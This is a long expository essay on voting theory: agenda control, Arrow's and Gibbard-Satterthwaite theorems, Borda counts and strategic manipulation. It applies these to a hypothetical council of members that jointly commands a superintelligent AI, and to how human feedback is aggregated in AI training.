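The research on agendas concerns human chairs, so applying it to a council with a superintelligence requires inference. An obedient AI that drafts the list of orders holds a chair's position but has no ambitions of its own, so the chair's power probably passes to whoever tells it how to draft. For example, a request for the three best uses of the spare capacity doesn't specify whose standard of "best" applies. The member who writes that standard into the AI's instructions may have settled most of the outcome before anyone votes.

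Ordinary software, rather than a superintelligence, could find a favourable sequence by searching a table of which orders beat which. A computer can also easily work out how a bloc of members should vote, though that problem looks harder. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) gives a method for the successive procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the number of voters multiplied by the number of options.

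Human chairs often lack accurate knowledge of their colleagues' preferences and the ingenuity to invent an order that just enough of them will slightly prefer. A superintelligence could supply both, especially if it had spent months talking to every member. That would remove two of the practical limits on McKelvey's all-powerful chair.

If every member can ask the AI what outcome an agenda would produce, they should become sophisticated voters, which should protect them from a chair who must fix the sequence in advance. It would not protect them from a chair who makes proposals one at a time, because the result of Ali and colleagues already assumes that everyone looks ahead perfectly. Equal access to advice therefore does not reduce the value of the formal right to propose.

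### Taking the agenda away from the chair

A council could draw the sequence of votes by lot. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins the pairwise votes in any sequence, so the lottery does no harm. In the running example, each of the three orders wins with probability one-third, whether or not the members look ahead. That is fair to A, B and C, but it replaces the chair's choice with chance. The lottery also leaves the list of options open to manipulation. If someone adds W and the members vote sincerely, settlement's chance rises from four in twelve to five in twelve. B, whose favourite is settlement, could therefore gain by nominating W, even though B prefers the existing reserve to W.

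Another safeguard is to have the existing order enter the voting last, which Feld, Grofman and Miller describe as normal in Anglo-American parliaments. Any other option must then beat it directly to win. With Z in force, neither W nor X could win, and the chair could get nothing better than Y. This protection fails if the chair can reopen the question later, because Y is then the existing order and the chair can propose X.

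Even when everyone can make proposals, the last proposal can matter more than all the others. Ali and colleagues cite a model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which different members take turns proposing packages of benefits, and the final proposer is effectively a dictator. *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024) examines choosing the proposer at random. This gives members an equal chance of having the advantage, but whoever is chosen to propose last still has it.

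A council can avoid a sequence of votes by having each member rank all the options on a single ballot. In the running example, however, no rule for counting these ballots can pick a winner if it treats all members alike and all options alike. Suppose the rule picked X. If A's ranking is given to B, B's to C and C's to A, the rule must still pick X, because it ignores who cast each ballot. If X is then renamed Y, Y renamed Z and Z renamed X, the rule must pick Y, because it treats all options alike. But these two changes together restore the original rankings, for which the rule picked X. The same argument rules out Y and Z. The rule can only declare a tie, so whoever controls the tie-break controls the result. A lottery would be the natural tie-break.

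Single-ballot rules also differ in how much near-copies of an option can affect the result. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test called *independence of clones*, which a rule passes if adding or removing copies of an option never changes whether some version of it wins. Voting for one favourite and the Borda count both fail, as the examples above show. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, passes except when there are ties. The test matters more for a council whose AI can produce fifty versions of any plan than for most electorates.

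### Voting on the voting rule

The members may also vote on which rule to use. If they already know the question it will be used to decide, they will judge each rule by the order it would produce. If one rule would lead the council to X, another to Y and a third to Z, the rules form the same majority cycle as the orders.

*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* credits Semih Koray with the first analysis of this problem, in 2000. A rule is *self-selective* if it chooses itself when the members use it to choose among rules. Gafni (2025) summarises Koray's main result in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*. With at least three options, a rule that treats the options alike and respects unanimous wishes is guaranteed to choose itself only if it is a dictatorship. A dictatorship chooses itself because the dictator has no reason to replace a rule that already gives them their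 favourite order.

Members are less partisan when they don't yet know what questions will come up. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) studies constitutions that have one rule for ordinary business and possibly another for amendments. Barberà and Jackson call a constitution *self-stable* if the society would not use the constitution's own rules to change it.

Suppose that each of three members is equally likely to favour or oppose any future order, independently of the others, and wants the best chance of getting their way. Under majority rule, each gets their way 75% of the time. If every new order needs unanimity, this falls to 62.5%, because blocking orders that members dislike doesn't make up for losing so many that they want. All three would therefore vote to abandon unanimity. Gafni gives the Articles of Confederation as an example. They required all thirteen American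 states to agree to changes, and were replaced by a constitution that needed only nine to ratify it, although its supporters bypassed the old amendment rule.

Gafni proves that under similar assumptions, with an odd number of members, simple majority is the only rule that survives a vote held under itself, provided every permitted rule treats the members alike. It is much less secure if they may also propose unequal rules. In a council of eleven, each member gets their way about 62% of the time. Six of them can vote to exclude the other five, which raises their own chance to 66%. Four of those six can then exclude two more, and three of the four can exclude the last:

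| Members with a vote | Chance that each gets their way | Votes for the next exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 62% | 6 of 11 |
| 6 | 66% | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | 69% | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 75% | none succeeds |

An excluded member gets their way only half the time, by coincidence. The process stops at three because any two members who agree already get their way under majority rule. Another rule could help one of the two only on questions where they disagree, at the other's expense, so no two members would both gain from a change. A rule under which two members must both approve every order survives for the same reason.

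Even a council of three is safe only if members vote to keep the rule when a change makes no difference to them. Suppose someone proposes that an order should pass whenever A or B supports it. A and B would still get their way 75% of the time, while C would drop to 50%. If A and B shrug and vote yes, A can then propose a dictatorship by A and pass it with A's own vote. Gafni proves that when indifferent members may vote either way, every rule that allows any change at all either is a dictatorship already or can lead to one. (He treats a rule that always does the opposite of what one member reports as a dictatorship in disguise, since that member can simply report the opposite.)

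These members are as myopic as McKelvey's voters. Three of the six who carry out the first exclusion will later lose their own votes, and they might refuse to take part if they saw that coming. Gafni acknowledges this and leaves far-sighted voters for future work. He also assumes at first that members only want to win. When he adds a shared interest in correct decisions, larger groups can survive because many fallible judges are more accurate together than a few. This reason for keeping colleagues weakens as each member's judgment improves, so Gafni suggests that AI could shrink the stable ruling group considerably. This is worrying for a council whose members all have superintelligent advice.

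The council can avoid this by using different rules for ordinary orders and amendments, as Barberà and Jackson allow. If ordinary orders need a simple majority and amendments need unanimity, the council of eleven can't shrink, because nobody would vote for their own exclusion. The members wouldn't all agree to any other change either, since under the same assumptions no rule gives all eleven a better chance than simple majority does.

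Gafni objects that an ordinary vote can change a constitution even if nobody calls it an amendment. A council might order its AI to take all further instructions on security from A, and then find that security covers far more than it expected. The amendment rule would protect the members only if the AI treated such an order as an amendment, whatever the majority called it.

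## Arrow's theorem: what no way of combining rankings can achieve

So far, every rule has given A, B and C a cycle, a tie or whatever the chair wanted. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow settled the question of whether a cleverer rule exists. He listed some properties that any decent rule should have and proved that no rule has all of them.

### Five conditions

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the whole council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) breaks Arrow's requirements into five conditions. With three or more options and a finite number of members, no rule meets all five.

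| Condition | What it requires | A rule for A, B and C that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every profile allowed | The rule gives an answer whatever rankings the members hold | Majority voting on each pair, used only when preferences are single-peaked on the same line |
| A complete and transitive ranking | Any two options are either ranked or tied, and if X is at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as high as Z | Majority voting on each pair, used for every profile |
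| Unanimity | If every member prefers X to Y, the council ranks X above Y | A permanent ranking of Z, Y, X, whatever the members want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The council's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each member ranks X against Y | The Borda count |
| No dictator | No member's preference always prevails | Copying A's ranking |

The council can therefore have any four of these conditions, but never all five.

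Independence is the least obvious of Arrow's conditions. Suppose A, B and C use the Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second. Medicine (X), space settlement (Y) and the reserve (Z) get three points each. C then decides settlement is better than medicine and changes their ranking from Z, X, Y to Z, Y, X. Settlement now has four points, the reserve three and medicine two. The council has moved settlement above the reserve, although no member has changed how they rank those two.

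A council usually knows something about its members, so it may be able to relax the first condition. Arrow noted, for example, that a rule for dividing goods among selfish people need only handle selfish rankings. Majority voting still fails in that case, because when everyone ranks selfishly, every division of a resource loses to another.

### Why only a dictator is left

The usual proof examines which coalitions can determine the council's ranking. A coalition is *decisive* for X over Y if the council ranks X above Y whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever the other members prefer.

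A group that can decide one pair of options against opposition can decide every pair. Suppose A and B can get X ranked above Y when C disagrees. Suppose also that A and B both rank the options in the order X, Y, Z, while C puts Y first. The council ranks X above Y by assumption, and Y above Z because everyone prefers Y to Z. Since the council's ranking is transitive, it must put X above Z. This argument doesn't depend on how C ranks X against Z, and by independence it doesn't matter where anyone places Y, so A and B are decisive for X over Z.

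If A and B instead rank order Z first, X second and Y third, and C puts X last, then by the same reasoning A and B are decisive for Z over Y. Repeating these two steps shows that they are decisive for every pair of orders.

A decisive coalition can also shrink. All three members together are decisive, because the council must adopt any preference they all share. Suppose C ranks the options X, Y, Z, while A and B both rank them Y, Z, X. Everyone prefers Y to Z, so the council ranks Y above Z. If it also ranks X above Z, C has prevailed alone against A and B. If it doesn't, it ranks Z at least as high as X, and therefore Y above X, so A and B have prevailed against C. Either C alone or A and B together are decisive for one pair of options, and therefore for every pair.

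If the decisive coalition is A and B, the running example splits it. A ranks the orders X, Y, Z, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and C ranks them Z, X, Y. A and B both prefer Y to Z, so the council ranks Y above Z. If the council ranks X above Z, A has prevailed alone, because B and C both prefer Z. If not, it ranks Y above X, and B has prevailed alone, because A and C both prefer X. Either way, one member is decisive for every pair and is therefore a dictator. In a larger council, the same argument keeps splitting the decisive coalition until one member remains. The rankings that show majority voting fails are therefore enough to show that every other rule fails too.

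### Dictators, oligarchies and vetoes

Forethought's proposed project, in which the US would hold a 52% voting share, illustrates the dictatorship that the theorem allows. The US would win every simple majority vote, so it would be a dictator in Arrow's sense for most of the project's business. The other countries could make a difference only where the US is indifferent. The project would have a coherent ranking because it would adopt the US's ranking.

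A council that dislikes this can ask for less than a full ranking. Arrow's transitivity covers ties as well as strict preferences, so if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X must tie with Z. In 1969 the economist Amartya Sen showed that a rule without a dictator exists if only strict preferences have to be transitive. His rule ranks one order above another when everyone agrees, and otherwise declares a tie. Suppose the council also considers W, an order that all three members rank just below Z. Then Z is above W and every other pair ties. X ties with both Z and W even though Z is above W, which Arrow's transitivity would forbid. The rule eliminates only W, which every member already ranked below Z.

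Every alternative to Sen's rule has a similar defect. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) gives a proof from 1969 that all rules of this kind are *liberum veto oligarchies*, named after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. A fixed set of members gets its way whenever they all agree, and the council declares a tie whenever they disagree. Under Sen's rule this oligarchy is the whole council, and in a dictatorship it is one member. If it were only A and B, the council would rank settlement above the reserve, because they agree on that, but it could not rank medicine against either, and C's views would make no difference.

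The council could instead leave some pairs unranked. Bossert et al. trace this approach to the economist John Weymark, who kept transitivity and dropped completeness. The resulting rule ranks options only where the members are unanimous. Orders A, B and C would then be unranked instead of tied, and the council would still not have chosen one for the AI to carry out.

An even weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. Suppose one order beats another when A and at least one colleague prefer it. In the running example, X beats Y with the votes of A and C, and Y beats Z with the votes of A and B. Z does not beat X, because A opposes it. X, the medicine order, is therefore the only one unbeaten. A can't make X beat Z without help, so A isn't a dictator, but A can veto any change and has the result A wanted. According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009),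 weakening transitivity has usually led to some weak form of dictatorship like this one. The US would have much the same veto over the AGI project's major decisions.

### One order instead of a ranking

The council may object that it doesn't need a ranking, because it has to give the AI only one command. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, explains that Arrow thought of the ranking as a contingency plan. If the AI reported that the medical programme was impossible, the council could move on to its second choice, although the members could also just vote again.

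A similar theorem holds even for rules that produce only a winner, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Unanimity now means that an order can't win if everyone prefers some other order to it. One way to state independence is that if X wins and Z loses, Z can't become the winner unless some member changes how they rank X relative to Z.

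Suppose a rule with these properties picks medicine for A, B and C, although B and C prefer the reserve to medicine. Now suppose every member moves settlement to the bottom of their ranking. Settlement can't win, because everyone prefers medicine to it. The reserve can't win either, because nobody has changed how they rank it against medicine. Medicine must win again, although B and C now rank the reserve first, so A has prevailed alone. If the rule had originally picked settlement or the reserve, B or C would have gained the same power.

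Arrow also wanted choices from different lists of options to fit together, so that the result would not depend on how it was reached. Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. Suppose the members divide a list into smaller groups, choose from each, and then choose among the winners. A rule is *path independent* if the way they divide the list never affects the result. Majority voting is not path independent, because if A, B and C vote sincerely, whichever order they hold back until the final vote wins.

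The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that path independence requires only that strict preferences be transitive. A council can therefore satisfy path independence without a dictator, but any rule that also meets Arrow's other conditions is an oligarchy of the kind Gibbard described.

In a second paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard traces the impossibility mainly to two requirements. Independence means that the choice ignores what members think of unavailable options. "Fixity" means that the choice follows a single ranking that stays the same whatever is available. Gibbard argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines fixity. If the council should ignore an option once it becomes unavailable, its comparison of the remaining options might reasonably change. A council that accepts this can recount its ballots whenever the AI finds that it can't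 carry out an order, but it must tolerate some odd reversals in how it ranks the remaining options.

### The case for counting points

One such reversal comes from an example of Maskin's, adapted here to a council of eleven. Five members rank order X first, Z second and Y third, while six rank Y first, X second and Z third. Under the Borda count, X gets 16 points, Y gets 12 and Z gets 5. If Z becomes impossible and the council recounts, Y beats X by six points to five.

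Many people would call that a flaw. The independence condition rules it out and also prevents the vote-splitting that let a chair defeat medicine by dividing it into two orders. The political scientist Iain McLean adds that rules that violate independence are easy to manipulate. When critics raised this problem with the Borda count, Borda reportedly answered that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

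Maskin nevertheless thinks independence is too strict, because it prevents a rule from using useful evidence about how much members care. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the options in advance, so each is equally likely to be a member's first, second or third choice. The gap between how much a member likes X and Y will then be larger on average if the member ranks Z between them than if Z is above or below both. In the example, the five who prefer X to Y rank Z between them, while the six who prefer Y rank the two next to each other, so X's victory might reflect a strongly committed minority.

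Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The council's ranking of X against Y may also depend on how many options each member places between them, but on nothing else about the other options. He proves that the Borda count is then the only rule that handles every profile and also meets five further requirements:

- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- It responds in the right direction when members change their minds.
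- It doesn't jump at a tie, so if a series of profiles that rank X at least level with Y approaches some limit, X is at least level with Y there too.
- If separate groups of voters all produce the same strict ranking, its top option also comes first when they vote together.

Nearly every voting rule in use meets the last five, so in practice the weakened form of independence is what singles out Borda.

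Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, not a council of three, and he leaves the question open for finite groups. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three options that meet the weakened condition, treat members and options alike and respect unanimity. Some of these rules work for large enough finite groups. Maskin excludes them only through his requirement about separate groups, so the case for Borda depends on more than the weakened condition. Gendler also proves that if a finite group's members can hold only the three rankings in the running example, Borda is the only rule left. But Borda gives A, B and C a three-way tie, so it does not settle their choice.

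For a council, the assumption about what the observer knows is the more serious problem. Maskin defends it by supposing that a society adopts its rule before anyone knows which options will come up. But somebody later writes those options, and may know the members' preferences very well. In the earlier example, a near-copy helped Y beat X under the Borda count. Maskin's observer would take the near-copy as evidence that Y's supporters care more, when it shows only that someone drafted another order. The Borda count is therefore much safer if the members settle the list of orders before anyone can see how they would rank it.

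### How much each member cares

The council might want to measure the strength of its members' preferences directly. Arrow excluded this information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Sen later confirmed that measuring each member's preferences on a separate scale doesn't avoid the impossibility. To avoid it, the scales must also be comparable between members.

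The earlier vote on P and Q shows why. Q won on total scores by 35 to 18. If the members' scores share no common scale, the three who scored P at 6 and Q at 5 could just as well multiply all their scores by ten. P would then win by 180 to 170, although nobody's preferences had changed.

A council can partly avoid Arrow's result by having members grade each order with words such as "good" or "terrible", then ranking the orders by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading. The method works only if members mean much the same thing by each grade. If B says "terrible" where A would say "acceptable" for the same judgment, the council again faces the problem of comparing its members' judgments.

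John Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by another route in 1955. Suppose that each member handles gambles consistently, by maximising expected utility, and that the council does too. Suppose also that when every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the council. Harsanyi proved that the council's utility must then have the form

*W* = *a* × *u*(A) + *b* × *u*(B) + *c* × *u*(C),

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Here *u*(A) is A's utility on A's own scale, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. The members' utilities together determine the council's, because two gambles that are equally good for every member are equally good for the council. A fifty-fifty gamble also lies halfway between its two outcomes on everyone's scale, including the council's. Only a weighted sum keeps all these halfway points in agreement.

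Suppose the three members value their orders like this:

| | Medicine (X) | Settlement (Y) | Reserve (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Total if C counts double | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The cycle is gone, but the choice between settlement and the reserve now depends on the members' weights, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply. The council can't avoid weights, because the theorem shows that if an AI handles risk consistently on the council's behalf and is indifferent whenever all the members are, it acts as though it had given each member a weight, even if nobody chose one.

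Maskin repeats a common criticism of Harsanyi's argument, that gambles reveal a member's attitude to risk, which is not the same as how much the member cares, and that this attitude is of doubtful relevance when the choice involves no uncertainty. The second point has less force for a council that commands a superintelligence, since hardly any of its orders would have certain results. The first still applies, because a cautious member and a bold one might care equally about medicine and accept very different gambles to get it.

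### Could a superintelligence make the comparison?

Maskin writes that there is no known experiment for verifying strength of preference, as there is for verifying that someone prefers X to Y. A superintelligence might find one. It could probably predict how each member would choose between any two gambles, which would complete each member's own scale of preference strength. It might also learn enough about brains to compare how much two people suffer or enjoy something. If there is a fact about whether C's disappointment is worse than A's, a sufficiently capable AI is more likely to discover it than a committee is. It would also rely less on what the members say, which matters because they have reason to exaggerate.

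Even with better measurement, the council would have to decide what to measure. B wants to settle space for the sake of people who will live long after B is dead. B might have excellent reasons for this but only mild feelings about it, and it would be strange to give B less weight than a colleague who gets upset more easily. The AI could report how intensely each member feels, how much each would sacrifice, or how many people each order would help, but measurement alone could not show which of these should determine the members' weights. The members would have to agree on that, and they would presumably notice which answer favoured their own preferred order.

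### From impossibility to design

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare an AI's outputs, a model learns from their judgments how to score outputs, and developers train the AI to score highly. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align an AI this way while respecting democratic norms. Two companies could collect identical judgments and produce different AIs by combining them differently, so he wants developers to disclose the voting rules they use.

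The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It shows that no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, and nobody has shown that democracy requires one of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives. A developer who gives up that condition can choose from many rules that treat everyone equally.

Mishra's second argument uses Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect both unanimity and the rights of two people. In Sen's story, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than waste it. If each man may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, the prude's choice puts "nobody" above "the prude", and the lewd man's puts "the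 lewd man" above "nobody". But both men prefer that the prude read it rather than the lewd man, so unanimity puts "the prude" above "the lewd man", which completes a cycle.

Mishra infers from this that any AI trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some way, and that developers should build AIs for narrower groups. That goes too far, because Sen proved only that some profiles produce a clash. Mishra's own example, about how an AI should describe a political party, doesn't produce a clash, because the ranking that respects the rights he describes also respects everything his two people agree on.

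Conitzer and colleagues mention Mishra only in a footnote, but they draw a more useful lesson from Arrow. To avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes when combining rankings, developers must weaken independence, and the work lies in choosing among the rules that remain. The choice matters a great deal. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
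| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Z wins under the Borda count and X wins under instant-runoff voting. Y wins under *ranked pairs*, which deals with this cycle by ignoring the majority with the smallest margin.

Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same set of AI outputs, then combining their rankings with an explicitly chosen rule before the scoring model learns from them. They also warn that near-copies, which may be common among chatbot answers, can distort the results of the Borda-like rule used in ordinary training.

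Both papers were written when the leading companies aligned their models mainly through this kind of feedback. Later work, such as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), also treats the voting rules hidden in training methods as something to study and improve. A council that votes on orders can write its rule down, so it doesn't have to work out a hidden one. If it gives up independence, as Conitzer and colleagues advise, its members will also have to decide who may add an order to the list and when the list closes.

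## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem: why honest voting cannot always be the best policy

Arrow's theorem assumes that each ballot gives the member's true ranking and does not address whether members have any reason to vote honestly. Under a strategyproof rule, no member can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, so members never need to guess how their colleagues will vote before deciding how to vote themselves.

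The cycle among A, B and C shows how hard this is to achieve. From best to worst, A ranks the orders X, Y, Z, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Suppose their rule adopts any order that at least two of them rank first, and uses a fixed method to pick one when all three favourites differ. If it picks X for this profile, B's last choice wins. B can do better by ranking Z first, because C also ranks Z first and Z then wins. If it picks Y, C can join A by ranking X first. If it picks Z, A can join B by ranking Y first. Whichever order the rule picks, one member has a reason to misreport their preferences.

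### The theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the general result in 1973 and 1975. It applies to rules that pick exactly one order for every profile without using chance. If at least three orders can win and members may hold any rankings, the rule is either a dictatorship or manipulable, meaning that in at least one profile some member gains by misreporting their ranking. The theorem concerns a single winner, not a full ranking as in Arrow's theorem (Demuynck 2026, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*).

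A council could get honest ballots by allowing only two orders to win. A majority vote between two orders is strategyproof, since voting for the one you like less can only help that order win. But the members would then fight over which two orders reach the ballot, and whoever controlled the agenda would have the advantage again.

### How it follows from Arrow

Suppose a strategyproof rule picks X, and one member then changes their ballot without moving anything from below X to above it. X must still win. If Y won instead, there would be two possibilities:

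- The old ballot ranked Y above X. A member who truly held that ranking would have gained by submitting the new ballot.
- The old ballot ranked X above Y. The new one does too, so a member who truly held the new ranking would have gained by submitting the old ballot.

Suppose X wins in one profile and Z in another, although each member ranks X against Z the same way in both. We can build a third profile by moving X and Z to the top of every ballot, keeping each member's preference between them, and listing the other orders alphabetically below. Compared with the first profile, nothing has overtaken X on any ballot, so X must win. Compared with the second, nothing has overtaken Z, so Z must win. The rule can't pick both, so no strategyproof rule can produce that pair of results.

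Z therefore can't replace X as the winner unless some member changes how they rank the two, which is the independence condition for rules that pick a single order. A similar argument shows that an order can't win if everyone prefers another order that the rule is able to pick. These two properties were enough to give A, B or C sole power when the council wanted one order instead of a ranking, so they also make a strategyproof rule a dictatorship. This means that a council that escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up this kind of independence, for example by adopting the Borda count, also gives up any guarantee of honest ballots.

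### Scores, conversations and several winners

Abandoning rankings doesn't help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a wider theorem about *game forms*, which are procedures that turn participants' actions, such as ticking boxes, giving scores or making speeches, into an outcome. If chance plays no part and at least three outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship can guarantee every member an action that is best whatever the others do. A dictator here is a member who can force any possible outcome.

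Approval voting shows what the wider theorem adds. Each member approves as many orders as they like, and the order with the most approvals wins. Suppose Z wins any tie that includes it, and Y wins a tie between X and Y. Member A prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and can approve X alone or both X and Y. If B approves only Y and C approves only X, A should approve X alone, because approving both would create a tie that Y wins. If B approves only Y and C approves only Z, A should approve both, because approving X alone would create a three-way tie that Z wins. Both of A's possible ballots are honest, since A prefers every order approved to every order left out, but A still has to guess how the others will vote to choose between them.

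The same problem arises if each member has a long private conversation with the AI, which then picks an order by some fixed standard of fairness. What the members tell it is an elaborate ballot. Ratings of an AI's answers are messages too, and *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that people may rate strategically. Gibbard's theorem does not rule out using lotteries or evidence that the members can't control.

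Perhaps each member could tell their true preferences to a personal AI that votes as strategically as possible on their behalf. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers a related use of AI assistants, to represent people who would otherwise abstain. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe the *revelation principle*. Roughly, if strategic members would reach a good equilibrium under one system, one can build another that reaches the same outcomes from honest reports, because it strategises for them.

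Honesty is then best on average, given what each member believes about the others. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, because a member who learned what the others had actually reported might still gain by deceiving their own assistant. Critics also object that the principle assumes participants have unlimited computing power, though that is less far-fetched for a council advised by a superintelligence.

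John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the theorem in 2000 to rules that can declare several winners. They considered optimists, who judge a set of winners by the best order in it, and pessimists, who judge it by the worst. If there are at least three orders, any of them can be the sole winner, and neither kind of member can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, then at least one member's favourite is always among the winners. If the rule also treats all members alike, every member's favourite is always among the winners, so when A, B and C favour X, Y and Z, all three orders win. The AI can't devote the same capacity to all three, so the council must still choose one. Conitzer and Walsh explain that adding any fixed method of choosing among the winners makes the original theorem apply again.

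### Three strategists and a Borda count

Another council of three uses the Borda count to choose among four orders. Each member's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the fourth none.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | X | Z | W |

These members would all be content with either X or Y. If they vote honestly, X wins by eight points to seven. Member 3 can change the result by reporting the ranking Y, Z, W, X, which lowers X's score by two points, so Y wins by seven to six.

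Suppose members 1 and 2 see this coming. Either of them could restore X by reporting X, Z, W, Y. If both do it without consulting each other, they take so many points from Y and give so many to Z that Z ties with X:

| Ballots | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 3 misreports | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Members 1 and 3 misreport | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| All three misreport | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

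If the tie-break favours Z, the council issues an order that nobody honestly ranked above third.

All three members in this example are *burying* a rival, which means ranking it lower than their true preferences would place it. A member can also *compromise* by promoting a tolerable order that has a better chance of winning than their favourite. The seventh member did this in the earlier vote on P, Q and R by voting for Q because R could not win.

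When ballots ask for scores, members can *exaggerate*. In the earlier vote on P and Q, Q won on total scores. If the three members who slightly preferred P instead report 10 for P and 0 for Q, P wins by 30 to 20. Once everyone exaggerates like this, adding up scores for two orders gives the same result as a majority vote, and the scores no longer reflect how much members care.

### How often a small council can be manipulated

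The theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile, which might be a rare curiosity. Jerry Kelly, and later Fuad Aleskerov and Eldeniz Kurbanov, compared voting rules by the share of profiles in which at least one member could gain if everyone else voted honestly. With three members and three orders, and ties going to X before Y and Y before Z, the shares are:

| Rule | Manipulable profiles out of 216 | Share |
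|---|---|---|
| Most first places wins | 36 | 16.7% |
| Borda count | 51 | 23.6% |
| Condorcet winner, or X if there is none | 24 | 11.1% |

The figure for first places is easy to check. If two members share a favourite, it wins and the third can't stop it. The three favourites all differ in 48 profiles, and X then wins on the tie-break. One of the two disappointed members can do better by backing the other's favourite, unless both rank X second. Both rank X second in a quarter of these profiles, which leaves 36 manipulable profiles. For the rule that picks the Condorcet winner, half of the 24 manipulable profiles are majority cycles.

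Adding a few members doesn't remove the problem. When the option with the most first places wins, the share rises to 18.5% with four members, 23.1% with five and 28.4% with ten. It falls towards zero only in much larger electorates, where one vote rarely changes the result. Like the earlier figures for cycles, these are based on impartial culture, so a real council could have a very different share.

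*Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyses real elections in which groups of four chose a leader from among themselves to take a quiz, and the leader's score determined the whole group's pay. Each participant stated how willing they were to lead, and the two most willing went to a run-off decided by the other two. In 70% of the elections, at least one participant had an incentive to act differently, for example by understating their willingness and dropping out. Such opportunities were evidently common, and people either missed them or didn't want to use them. However, the rule was unusual because it let voters decide whether to be candidates.

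No voting rule can make such opportunities vanishingly rare unless it is almost a dictatorship or almost always chooses between the same two orders. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved an early version of this for three options in 2008, and Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later proved a general one. If a rule differs from every unmanipulable rule on at least some fixed share of profiles, the chance that a random profile is manipulable can shrink as the council and its list of options grow, but no faster than one over a fixed power of their sizes. This guaranteed minimum is too small to be useful for a council of ten, so the direct counts are more informative for small groups.

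Members who coordinate have more opportunities to vote strategically. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very large class of rules, a coalition in a big electorate can almost always change the outcome if it is much larger than the square root of the number of voters, and almost never if it is much smaller. In a council of nine, the square root is three, so even a small faction might be enough, although the finding strictly concerns electorates that grow without limit.

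### Not knowing how the others will vote

Member 3 could safely bury X only if they knew roughly how members 1 and 2 would vote, so a council might hope that uncertainty about the others' ballots will keep everyone honest.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much a manipulator needs to know. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast one strategic ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. The networks received only summaries of the votes, such as how many first places each option had or which option would win each head-to-head vote. The researchers measured how much the networks' ballots improved the result for the voter over honest ballots.

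Knowing only the head-to-head results was often enough for a network to gain by voting dishonestly. With two of the three ways of generating preferences, sufficiently large networks learned to benefit from dishonest votes under all eight voting rules in the study. The Borda count was especially vulnerable. Instant-runoff voting was hard for networks with limited information to manipulate, although a manipulator who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot.

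The two most resistant rules overall, *Minimax* and *Split Cycle*, always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. With voters and options placed on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either rule.

A council with a superintelligence should pay more attention to how a rule performs against a fully informed manipulator. Instant-runoff voting resists manipulation largely because voters don't know how others will vote, and an AI that can predict every member's ballot would remove that protection. The council could forbid the AI from making such predictions, but the members would still make their own. The council's size can also affect how easily a rule is manipulated. Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, was barely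 manipulable with 11 voters and noticeably more so with 10, because an even number allows tied head-to-head votes.

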